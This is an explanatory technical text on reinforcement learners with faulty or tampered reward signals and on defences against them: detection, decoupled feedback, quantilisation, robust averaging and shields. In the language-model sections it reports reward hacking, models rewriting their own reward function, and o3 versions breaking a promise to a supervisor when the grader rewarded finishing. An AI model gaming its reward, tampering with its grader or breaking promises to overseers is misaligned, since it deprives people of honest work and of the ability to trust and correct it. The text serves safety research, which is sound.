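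Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning, which treats observed reward as true reward, in a simulated grid of 25 squares. One goal square had a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009. With four goal squares, the average true reward was still 0.009 because the faulty square still had the highest observed reward.

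### Why the error is not assumed to be small

An alternative is to assume that every observed reward is within a small distance *d* of the true reward. A learner could then simply maximise the observed reward, and would lose at most 2*d*/(1 − γ) of the return, as shown earlier.

Everitt and colleagues rejected this assumption because none of their examples, including the boat in the lagoon, satisfies it. In the shower example, the error can be as large as the whole range of rewards, so the bound allows any loss. They instead allowed errors of any size in a limited number of states.

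Whether the error in the reward signal is small everywhere or large in some conditions depends on the equipment. A pressure gauge accurate to 1% over its working range has a small error throughout that range. The same gauge with a broken wire has a large error, perhaps only in the conditions that broke the wire. An engineer who has calibrated the gauge has evidence that its error is small, but only for the conditions the calibration covered.

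### Errors that stand out from their surroundings

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a learner can find large errors if they stand out from the readings around them. They assume that the learner knows a distance between any two states, and that true rewards never differ by more than that distance:

$$|r(x)-r(y)| \le \text{distance}(x,y).$$

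Two readings conflict if they break this rule. As an illustration, take seven squares in a row, one unit apart, with a faulty sensor on square 3:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Reading | 1 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Conflicts | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm sorts the squares by their number of conflicts and starts with the one that has the most. Square 3 conflicts with five others, so the algorithm marks it as corrupt and ignores it. The next square has no conflicts with the remaining squares, so the algorithm stops.

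The procedure finds exactly the faulty states if each of them has more conflicts with correct states than any correct state has in total. Mancuso and colleagues call such corruption *spiky*. Under this condition, all the faulty states are at the top of the list. The procedure marks each one because it conflicts with at least one correct state. The remaining states are all correct and never conflict with each other, so the procedure marks none of them.

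The neighbours also limit what the true reward of a faulty state can be. Square 4 has a reward of 4 and is one unit away, so the reward of square 3 must be at least 3. Square 2 has a reward of 2, so the reward of square 3 can be at most 3. Here the two limits are equal, so the true reward must be 3. In general they leave a range, and the learner uses the lower limit as its reward. Mancuso and colleagues proved that this leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward if at least one such policy avoids all faulty states.

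This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the spikiness condition rules out the mirror world. In that world, the true rewards along the row run from 7 down to 1, and only square 4 has a correct reading. Square 1's reading is wrong but doesn't conflict with square 4's, so the corruption is not spiky. A learner can tell the two worlds apart only because its designers gave it the assumption that the mirror world cannot occur.

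Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two small grids where some squares showed a reward of 11 but were worth 6. An ordinary learner went to a faulty corner and earned a true return of 48 per episode. A learner using the detection method earned 64, the same as one that saw the true rewards, but needed about twice as many training episodes. The proof did not cover one of the grids, because its best route crossed faulty squares, but the method still worked there.

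The distance is hard to get right in a real plant because engineers have to supply it in advance, on the same scale as the rewards. If the true reward drops sharply at a critical temperature, the smoothness rule fails where safety depends on the reward, and the algorithm may mark correct readings as corrupt. The algorithm also misses errors that vary smoothly from state to state. The falsified costs that moved the simulated vehicle's stopping point were of this kind, and an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to prefer such errors.

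### Learners that change their own reward signal

So far the corruption function has stayed the same, so the shower breaks the sensor in the same way on every visit. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when a learner's actions can change the function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question. *Reward tampering* means that a learner inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward.

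Tampering differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. The boat in the lagoon hit real targets, and the game counted them correctly. But suppose a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The car has changed the link between its location and what the reward function receives, which Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the *inputs* of the reward function. A learner could also tamper with the function itself, by changing the code that computes the reward or the human feedback that updates it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a car that feeds false inputs to an intact reward function is also exploiting a weakness in it.

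The tank shows how ordinary Q-learning could arrive at tampering. Add a third action, "reset", which earns nothing on the step when the controller takes it but leaves the meter stuck at 2 from then on. Its action value is

$$0 + 0.99 \times \frac{2}{1-0.99} = 198,$$

compared with 100 for venting at every step. A controller that tries every action often enough will learn to reset the meter. It needs no concept of a meter or of cheating, because the higher readings that follow are enough. After the reset, venting and holding both read 2, so the action gap is zero and the rewards no longer give any reason to vent.

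Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which a robot should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. At first the reward function wrongly favours rocks. The robot can correct this by visiting the user, but on other squares it can switch the reward weight of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. It would get the most observed reward by setting both weights to +1 and pushing both kinds of object into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, the robot observes a reward of 2 per step, while the true reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

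A learner has an incentive to tamper with its reward process if it can affect that process and doing so raises its observed reward. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of which variables influence which, and look for a path from an action through the reward function to a later reward. Without such a path there is no incentive to tamper, but finding one in the diagram shows only that there may be an incentive.

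One way to remove the path is to have the robot judge predicted futures by its current reward function. By that standard, changing the function gains the robot nothing. But if the robot also foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid, such a robot avoids the user and collects rocks. A robot that plans as if its function would never change doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. The proof for this second robot assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the robot's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function's own settings. The robot must also predict future states and evaluate them, which the tank's Q-learning controller cannot do.

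When a robot rewarded for diamonds shares a camera with its reward function, taping a picture over the lens also stops the robot from seeing real diamonds. This drawback of tampering disappears if the reward comes from a separate sensor. An engineer who installs such a sensor, perhaps to make the measurement more reliable, may therefore strengthen the robot's incentive to tamper with it.

### What language models do with a doubtful reward

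Language models can read a description of a reward channel, so researchers can ask them directly whether it is faulty. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, used a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the reported results may reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the reporter has begun to state the opposite of every result. The reports are the same in both cases. The prompt then gives the verified result of one round. Under the rules of the game, a reporter that starts lying lies in every later round, so this one result is enough to distinguish the two cases.

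Nik Khah found that three large models recognised a lying reporter in 93% to 100% of cases but were worse at recognising an honest one. When nothing had changed and the verified result matched the report, a model with 72 billion parameters still accused the reporter of lying 38% of the time, although it was always right when the prompt stated the answer. Its accuracy also depended on which round the record covered, which should not matter. The models tested were older and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so current models might do better.

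Recognising the lie did not stop the models from following it. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked them which of two new buttons paid. Even in the games where the two Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, at least 80% of their choices were for the button that the liar said paid.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of small grid tasks to test language models when the observed reward can differ from the true one. In one task, the model should water tomatoes but can step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.3 and a true reward of 3.4. The prompts did not explain the task or the reward, so this gap is not evidence that the model deliberately falsified its sensor readings. In another task, a model got a high safety score for not avoiding a shutdown square, but its reasoning showed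 that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect.

Training can teach models to exploit flaws in how their reward is assigned. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including reward tampering, and models often learned to exploit them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies the simplest loophole, in which a model's reward is the grade it gives its own answer. Giving every answer full marks then maximizes reward, whatever the answer's quality, and the models' grades did inflate.

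Tampering that nobody has trained directly seems to be much rarer. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task, but in fewer than 1% of attempts. Further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. The review notes that this artificial sequence of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

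### Following the grader when it conflicts with the developer

A model may also follow its reward even though it has learned that the reward differs from what its developers want. This is hard to detect, because a model that pursues high reward and a model that pursues its developers' intent behave identically as long as the reward is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing a model's beliefs about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work.

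Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes in the style that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents describe both preferences because a model told only what the grader prefers might infer that users want the same thing.

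The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly indicated that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more often when its preferences conflicted with European law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

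In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though the task was hard to complete without it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other version swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
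|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents mainly made it much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that this honesty might not last if the model believed that nobody was grading it.

These models did not tamper with the grader in the promise test. They behaved like the learner in the 2017 theorem, which maximises observed reward, even though the documents they were given stated what their developers wanted. Detecting the error is not enough for such a learner, because it has no reason to prefer the true reward.

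The trend comes from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. It was also weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers had to revise their procedure many times before it worked reliably. If the method found no preference for the grader in a new model, they could not tell whether the model lacked one or had failed to absorb the documents.

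## What protects a controller whose reward signal may be wrong?

No protection works against every fault, so each method below assumes something about the fault, such as how many states it affects or how often it occurs. If the assumption is false, the method can fail completely, and the failure may not show in the controller's readings.

### Reports from other states

The house robot can measure the reward for standing in the shower only while it is in the shower, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues suggest *decoupled feedback*, in which the learner also receives reports about states it is not currently in. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, it could ask a person how good it is to stand in the shower.

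In their model, the learner receives one report at each step about the reward of a randomly chosen state. Whether the report is true depends on the state the learner is in, not the state the report describes. The learner can receive false reports in at most *q* states.

One example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports. Both states report that state 1 has a reward of 0 and state 2 has a reward of 1.

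| Learner | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With decoupled feedback | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require false reports from both states, which the assumption rules out. The ordinary learner gets information about each state only from that state, so if state 2 is faulty, its true reward may be 0, and if state 1 is faulty, its true reward may be 1.

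The example works because the reports agree. If the learner heard in state 2 that both states were worth 1, it could conclude that one state was faulty, but not which. Everitt and colleagues therefore require in general that the learner can get reports on every state either in at least one place that the designers have made safe, such as their laboratory, or in more than 2*q* places. With only 2*q* places, *q* false reports could tie with *q* true ones, but with one more, the true reports are always in the majority.

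Under this condition, a learner that explores at random finds all the true rewards in a finite expected time. The Bayesian learner from the previous section, which could have nearly the largest possible regret, now has a regret per step that shrinks to zero. However, the proof's upper limit on the learning time is about 20 billion steps for a problem with only 10 states, 4 actions and at most 5 expected steps between any two states.

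Whether the condition holds depends on where the robot can get information about each state. Stories about human behaviour can describe any state, and a supervisor can evaluate any state while the robot is in the laboratory. A robot that infers the reward by watching a person act gets less information, because each action mainly reveals information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a robot in state 2 always observes the person choosing the action that favours state 2. Either the person prefers that state, or the robot misperceives the person's actions there. In state 1, the person's actions have no effect and reveal nothing. A robot that considers faults unlikely stays in state 2, and if its perception was wrong, its regret is the largest possible.

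Decoupled feedback also does not protect against an error that is the same everywhere. If a supervisor wrongly believes that the shower is a good place for the robot, every report repeats the mistake, so the majority is wrong too. Comparing three pressure gauges fails for the same reason if one technician miscalibrated all of them.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupled feedback assumes that the learner cannot change which states are faulty. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to learners whose actions can alter their feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action is in the long run, and the learner is trained to maximize the rating of its current action instead of the total of later rewards. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries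 out one, and the supervisor rates the other.

Suppose a supervisor of the tank would rate venting 1, holding 0.5 and resetting the meter −1, but carrying out a reset adds 3 to whatever rating arrives in that step. If the controller asked about the action it was taking, resetting would get the highest rating, 2. With separate draws, a reset raises the rating of whichever action the controller happens to ask about. If it carries out a reset in a third of all steps, every action's average rating rises by 1:

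| Action | Supervisor's rating | Rating when the controller asks about the action it takes | Average rating with separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reset | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Venting again has the highest rating, so the controller learns to vent and resets less and less often. Uesato and colleagues proved that the method removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of corruptions. It also worked in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible.

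The method fails if tampering raises the rating of one particular action, for instance by persuading the supervisor that resets are good. If a single reset set all later ratings to the same number, the controller would learn nothing more from them. The supervisor also has to judge actions that the controller has not taken, which is harder than reading a meter.

### Choosing at random among good options

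*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs only the ordinary reward readings, so engineers can use it when they have no second source of reward information. The learner chooses at random among all options with high readings instead of taking the option with the highest.

In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the learner visits all *N* states, picks one at random from those with a reading of at least δ, and stays there. They make the same assumptions as before: at most *q* states are faulty, the learner can reach every state and stay in it, and states with high rewards are common. At least (1 − δ)*N* states then qualify, apart from faulty ones with readings that are too low. The chance of picking a faulty state is therefore at most *q*/((1 − δ)*N*), and any other choice earns at least δ per step. Since no policy can earn more than 1,

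$$\text{regret per step}\;\le\;1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

Raising δ selects better states but leaves fewer of them, so a faulty one makes up a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/*N*), which gives

$$\text{regret per step}\;\le\;1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of the states are faulty, the limit is about 0.06. For the house with 100 rooms and two faulty sensors, δ is 0.86 and the limit is 0.26. A quantilising learner picks at random one of the 15 rooms whose sensors read 0.86 or more. In the case where settling in the top room had a regret of 0.99 per step, its expected regret is 0.14. If all the sensors were correct, its expected regret from choosing at random would be 0.07 per step.

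Randomness helps against faults that attract a maximising learner, like the short circuit, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it would not help if faults were scattered at random.

Adding randomness to a controller's actions is not enough to protect it. Suppose one action leads to a state where the reward signal is correct and just below 1, and many other actions lead to a single state where the signal is 1 but the true reward is 0. A learner that picks actions at random usually ends up in the second state, whereas a quantilising learner chooses between the two states with equal probability.

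Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the 25-square grid from the previous section. Each goal is worth 0.9, each empty square is worth 0.1 and the faulty square is worth 0. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps. "Softmax" is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions that look better more often, but not always.

| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilisation (range over three thresholds) | Expected from an even choice |
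|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The last column is a simple calculation. All three thresholds select the same squares, the goals and the faulty one, so the threshold should make no difference. The results with two and four goals are close to this prediction. With one goal, the results are lower and vary widely with the threshold, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain why. The regret limit does not apply to this grid, because most squares have a low reward.

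The averages also don't show that the learner settles on one square in each run and stays there. With four goals, it settles on the faulty square in roughly one run in five. This failure may be acceptable for a robot that cleans a house, but not if the faulty reading hides a dangerous temperature.

Few real tasks let a controller earn a high reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a general version of quantilisation that chooses among policies that collect their rewards in different states. Its guarantee is weak when the controller spends much of its time travelling between rewards. It is also impractical because it must evaluate every possible policy. Everitt and colleagues speculate that quantilisation would have helped the racing boat, because circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, but they did not test this.

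### Replacing plain averages with robust ones

Quantilisation and decoupled feedback address faults that are tied to particular states. A different kind of fault falsifies an occasional reading anywhere. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, show how badly ordinary Q-learning can cope with this. In their example, one action earns 1 and another earns −1, and both lead to equally good futures. An attacker falsifies one reward in 100, reporting −199 for the better action and +199 for the worse one. The mean observed rewards are then

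$$0.99\times 1-0.01\times 199=-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.99\times1+0.01\times199=1,$$

so the learner chooses the wrong action. By reporting larger numbers, the attacker can push the values as far from the correct ones as desired without falsifying any more readings.

Their remedy is to store all the reward readings for each action in each state and replace the plain average with a *trimmed mean*. The algorithm splits the readings into two halves. It uses one half to find a lower and an upper cut-off that most readings lie between. In the other half, it moves any reading outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, then averages that half. Suppose the tank's noisy meter reads 0.2 or 1.8 with equal chance, and one reading in a set of 100 is a false −1,000. That reading lowers a plain average by about 10. With cut-offs at 0.2 and 1.8, the algorithm counts it as 0.2, so the average changes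 by less than 0.04.

A trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability, and an occasional bad estimate could still spread through the table. The algorithm therefore also caps each estimated reward at a limit that tightens as data accumulate.

### What error remains

Maity and Mitra developed the method in three papers. The table gives the two main terms of the bound on the value error, without constants and logarithms. *T* is the number of steps, ε is the share of false rewards, and σ is a bound on the size and noise of the true rewards. λ is the share of steps in which the learner tries its rarest state-action pair.

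| Paper | Data | Error that shrinks with more data | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Every action in every state at each step | $\dfrac{\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$ |
| 2025 | One action per step | $\dfrac{\sigma}{\lambda^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}$ |
| 2026 | One action per step, in batches | $\dfrac{\sigma}{\lambda^{1/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$ |

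The 2024 setting is unrealistic for a plant because a controller can take only one action at a time. The 2025 paper *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* covers a learner that follows a single path through its states. It also proves that no algorithm can eliminate an error proportional to σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ now measures only the noise.

Two different true reward signals can produce the same readings. Suppose the true reward is 10 in one step out of 100 and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the true reward were always zero, an attacker could produce the same data by changing one reading in 100 to 10. A learner cannot tell these cases apart, so its estimate of the mean reward must be off by at least 0.05 in at least one of them. At a discount factor of 0.99, the long-run discounted rewards in the two cases differ by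 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If the true rewards had no noise, most readings for each action would be identical and correct, and the learner could find the true reward exactly by taking the median.

The 2025 result's limit on the remaining error grows as the rarest action becomes rarer. If the learner tried that action once in 10,000 steps, the limit would be 10,000 times higher, although the lower bound contains no such factor. Maity and Mitra (2026) closed this gap in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*. Their learner collects a batch of steps long enough to include every action in every state many times. It then computes one robust estimate for each state-action pair and updates the whole table once.

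This result assumes that the attacker chooses what to report but not when. A random draw decides at each step whether the attacker may act, so if ε is 0.01, about 1% of the readings for every action are false. An attacker who could choose when to act might target one rare action. If the controller tried flushing in only one step out of 10,000, the attacker could falsify every reading for it and still change far less than 1% of all rewards. Robust averaging cannot recover a reward from readings that are all false, so it fails against the attacker in the section on falsification, who reports 0.4 each time the tank vents.

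The 2026 method also tolerates false reports of the next state, but these can do more harm than false rewards. They leave an error proportional to σε/(1 − γ)², which is 100σ when 1% of reports are false and the discount factor is 0.99. The corresponding figure for false rewards is 10σ.

In simulations, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the robust versions came close to the correct values. In one game tested in the 2025 paper, a walker loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off a cliff. The attacker replaced 10% to 30% of the cliff penalties with rewards of up to 100,000. The rewards recorded during training can then be very high even as the walker learns to fall, so the researchers judged each policy by its true return. The 2026 simulations used a discount factor of only 0.5, so they provide little evidence about controllers with long horizons. In some of them, 20% of the data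 was falsified, which is more than the theory covers.

To use these algorithms, an engineer has to supply an upper limit on the share of false rewards and an estimate of how often the learner tries its rarest action. The guarantee no longer holds if the limit on false rewards is too low, and it allows a larger error if the limit is too high.

### When the remaining error is larger than the gap

A limit on value error guarantees the right action only if the error is below half the action gap. With noise of size 1, one false reward in 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining value error is about 10, ignoring constants. Half the tank's action gap is 0.25, so the limit alone does not guarantee that the controller will vent.

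The tank would probably still be safe, because an error of 10 in the values corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in each mean reward, and the tank tolerates 0.25. But the choice between the two valves in the second section tolerates only about 0.0025. The remaining error would stay below that only if there were no more than about six false rewards in a million.

### Widening the action gap

If the value error cannot be reduced any further, a designer can try to enlarge the gap. Bellemare and colleagues do this by changing how Q-learning updates its table. Their *consistent* update calculates an action's value as if the controller will repeat that action whenever it finds itself in the same state again, instead of switching to the best action.

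In the tank, the state never changes, so the value of holding becomes the return from holding forever, which is 50 instead of 99.5. Venting is still worth 100, so the gap between the two values grows from 0.5 to 50, and the controller tolerates value errors of up to 25 instead of 0.25. The gap also no longer shrinks when the controller makes decisions more often, because holding forever earns half as much as venting regardless of how often it decides.

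Most systems rarely return to exactly the same state, so Bellemare and colleagues also study a more general rule based on Baird's *advantage learning*. After computing the usual target for an action, the learner subtracts a fraction α of the amount by which that action's current value falls short of the best one. If *g* is the original gap and *g′* the final one, then

$$g' = g+\alpha g', \qquad\text{so}\qquad g'=\frac{g}{1-\alpha}.$$

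For α = 0.9, the gap is ten times as large. Bellemare and colleagues prove that at least one best action still ranks first under a family of such rules if α is below 1 and the learner can store the values exactly.

Their experiments used approximate values, which the proof does not cover. In one, a controller had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1 km away, making 100 decisions per second. With a coarse table of values, the ordinary update at first produced policies that circled the goal forever, whereas the consistent update soon produced successful rides. Across 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than standard deep Q-learning on 37 and lower on one, with a median improvement of 8.4%.

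The rewards in these experiments were correct. Bellemare and colleagues prove that a rule preserves the best action under the reward the learner receives. If that reward is consistently wrong, a wider gap between the action values makes the wrong choice harder to overturn. With the tank's biased meter, ordinary Q-learning values holding at 110 and the alternative at 109.9. The consistent update lowers the alternative to 100, so the controller prefers holding by 10 instead of 0.1.

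### Shields that ignore the reward

The methods so far try to keep a faulty reward from changing the policy. A *shield* instead checks each action before the controller carries it out and, without relying on the reward, replaces any that are too dangerous. In the model reservoir, engineers could forbid the controller to shut the valve at the highest water level. False costs could then no longer make the reservoir overflow, although an attacker could still teach the controller to leave the valve open at the lowest level and earn nothing.

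Such a simple rule is not enough when danger develops over many steps or depends on chance. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, describe a shield for these cases. It uses two policies:

- The *task policy* proposes actions that earn reward.
- The *backup policy* learns only from a safety cost, which is 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

At step *t*, the shield allows the controller's proposed action only if taking it once and then following the backup policy would keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a limit $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the shield substitutes the backup policy's action. Engineers choose the limits so that they add up to at most ε over the whole run. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most ε, provided the system starts where the backup policy is safe enough. The proof holds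 for any task policy, including one that learned from false rewards.

For example, suppose the engineers at the plant with a gentle and a harsh setting accept a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps and divide it evenly, which allows a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step. The harsh setting's risk of 1 in 10,000 is ten times that limit, so the shield blocks it every time, however much reward it appears to earn.

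To do this, the shield has to estimate the risk correctly. RECREG has three modes, which differ in what the engineers must already know:

- In the *exact* mode they supply all the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step.
- In the *model-based* mode the system estimates these probabilities by counting what happens after each action.
- In the *model-free* mode it learns the risk of each action directly from the safety cost.

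The guarantees for the two learning modes hold only after enough experience, and rare hazards require a great deal of it. In the model-based mode, the number of visits the theorem requires grows with the inverse square of the permitted risk. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, this is about 10 billion uses of each action, or more than 300 years at one per second. A few accidents would show that the harsh setting exceeds its limit, but the controller would have to cause them first. The engineers therefore need to learn the risk of such hazards from another source.

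All three modes also need a list of what counts as unsafe, which can include conditions that depend on past events. In tests on the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The system used a neural network in this game to predict the effects of its actions, so any guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are. The system had few violations and scored higher than the other methods tested.

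In small simulated tasks, where the theory applies more directly, RECREG almost always reached the required level of safety. The exact mode met it in three of the four tasks for which Goodall and Belardinelli give detailed figures. In the fourth, the measured probability of staying safe was 95.1% (± 0.9 points), against a target of 96%.

A shield cannot prevent harm that its designers did not list. If they did not know that the harsh setting causes wear, the shield would allow that setting. A shield also needs accurate information about the system's state. An attacker who falsifies the water level reading can make a full reservoir look half empty, and the shield will then let the controller shut the valve.

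### Which protection fits which error

| Kind of error | Protection | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors in value estimates | Wider action gap | The reward itself favours the wrong action |
| Occasional false rewards, of any size | Trimmed mean or median | Most readings for one action are false, or the remaining error exceeds half the gap |
| Rewards that are always wrong in a few states | Decoupled feedback, or quantilisation if there is no second source | The same mistake affects most reports, or good states are rare |
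| Feedback that the controller's own actions can alter | Decoupled approval | Tampering favours one particular action, or its effect is permanent |
| A large error on an action that is rare in the data | A shield that blocks the action | Nobody knows that the action is harmful |
| A consistently biased or badly chosen reward | A shield, which limits the harm but does not correct the reward | The harm is not on the list of unsafe states |

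A reward model can belong in the fifth row even if its average error is small. The model that overestimated the reward for flushing did so every time, so neither a trimmed mean nor a wider gap would have stopped the controller from flushing.

Engineers can combine these protections, but a shared sensor can make several fail at once. If one faulty thermometer supplies both the reward and the shield's estimate of the temperature, the controller may learn to overheat the vessel while the shield allows every step. A separate thermometer for the shield would prevent this failure, unless both thermometers fail together.
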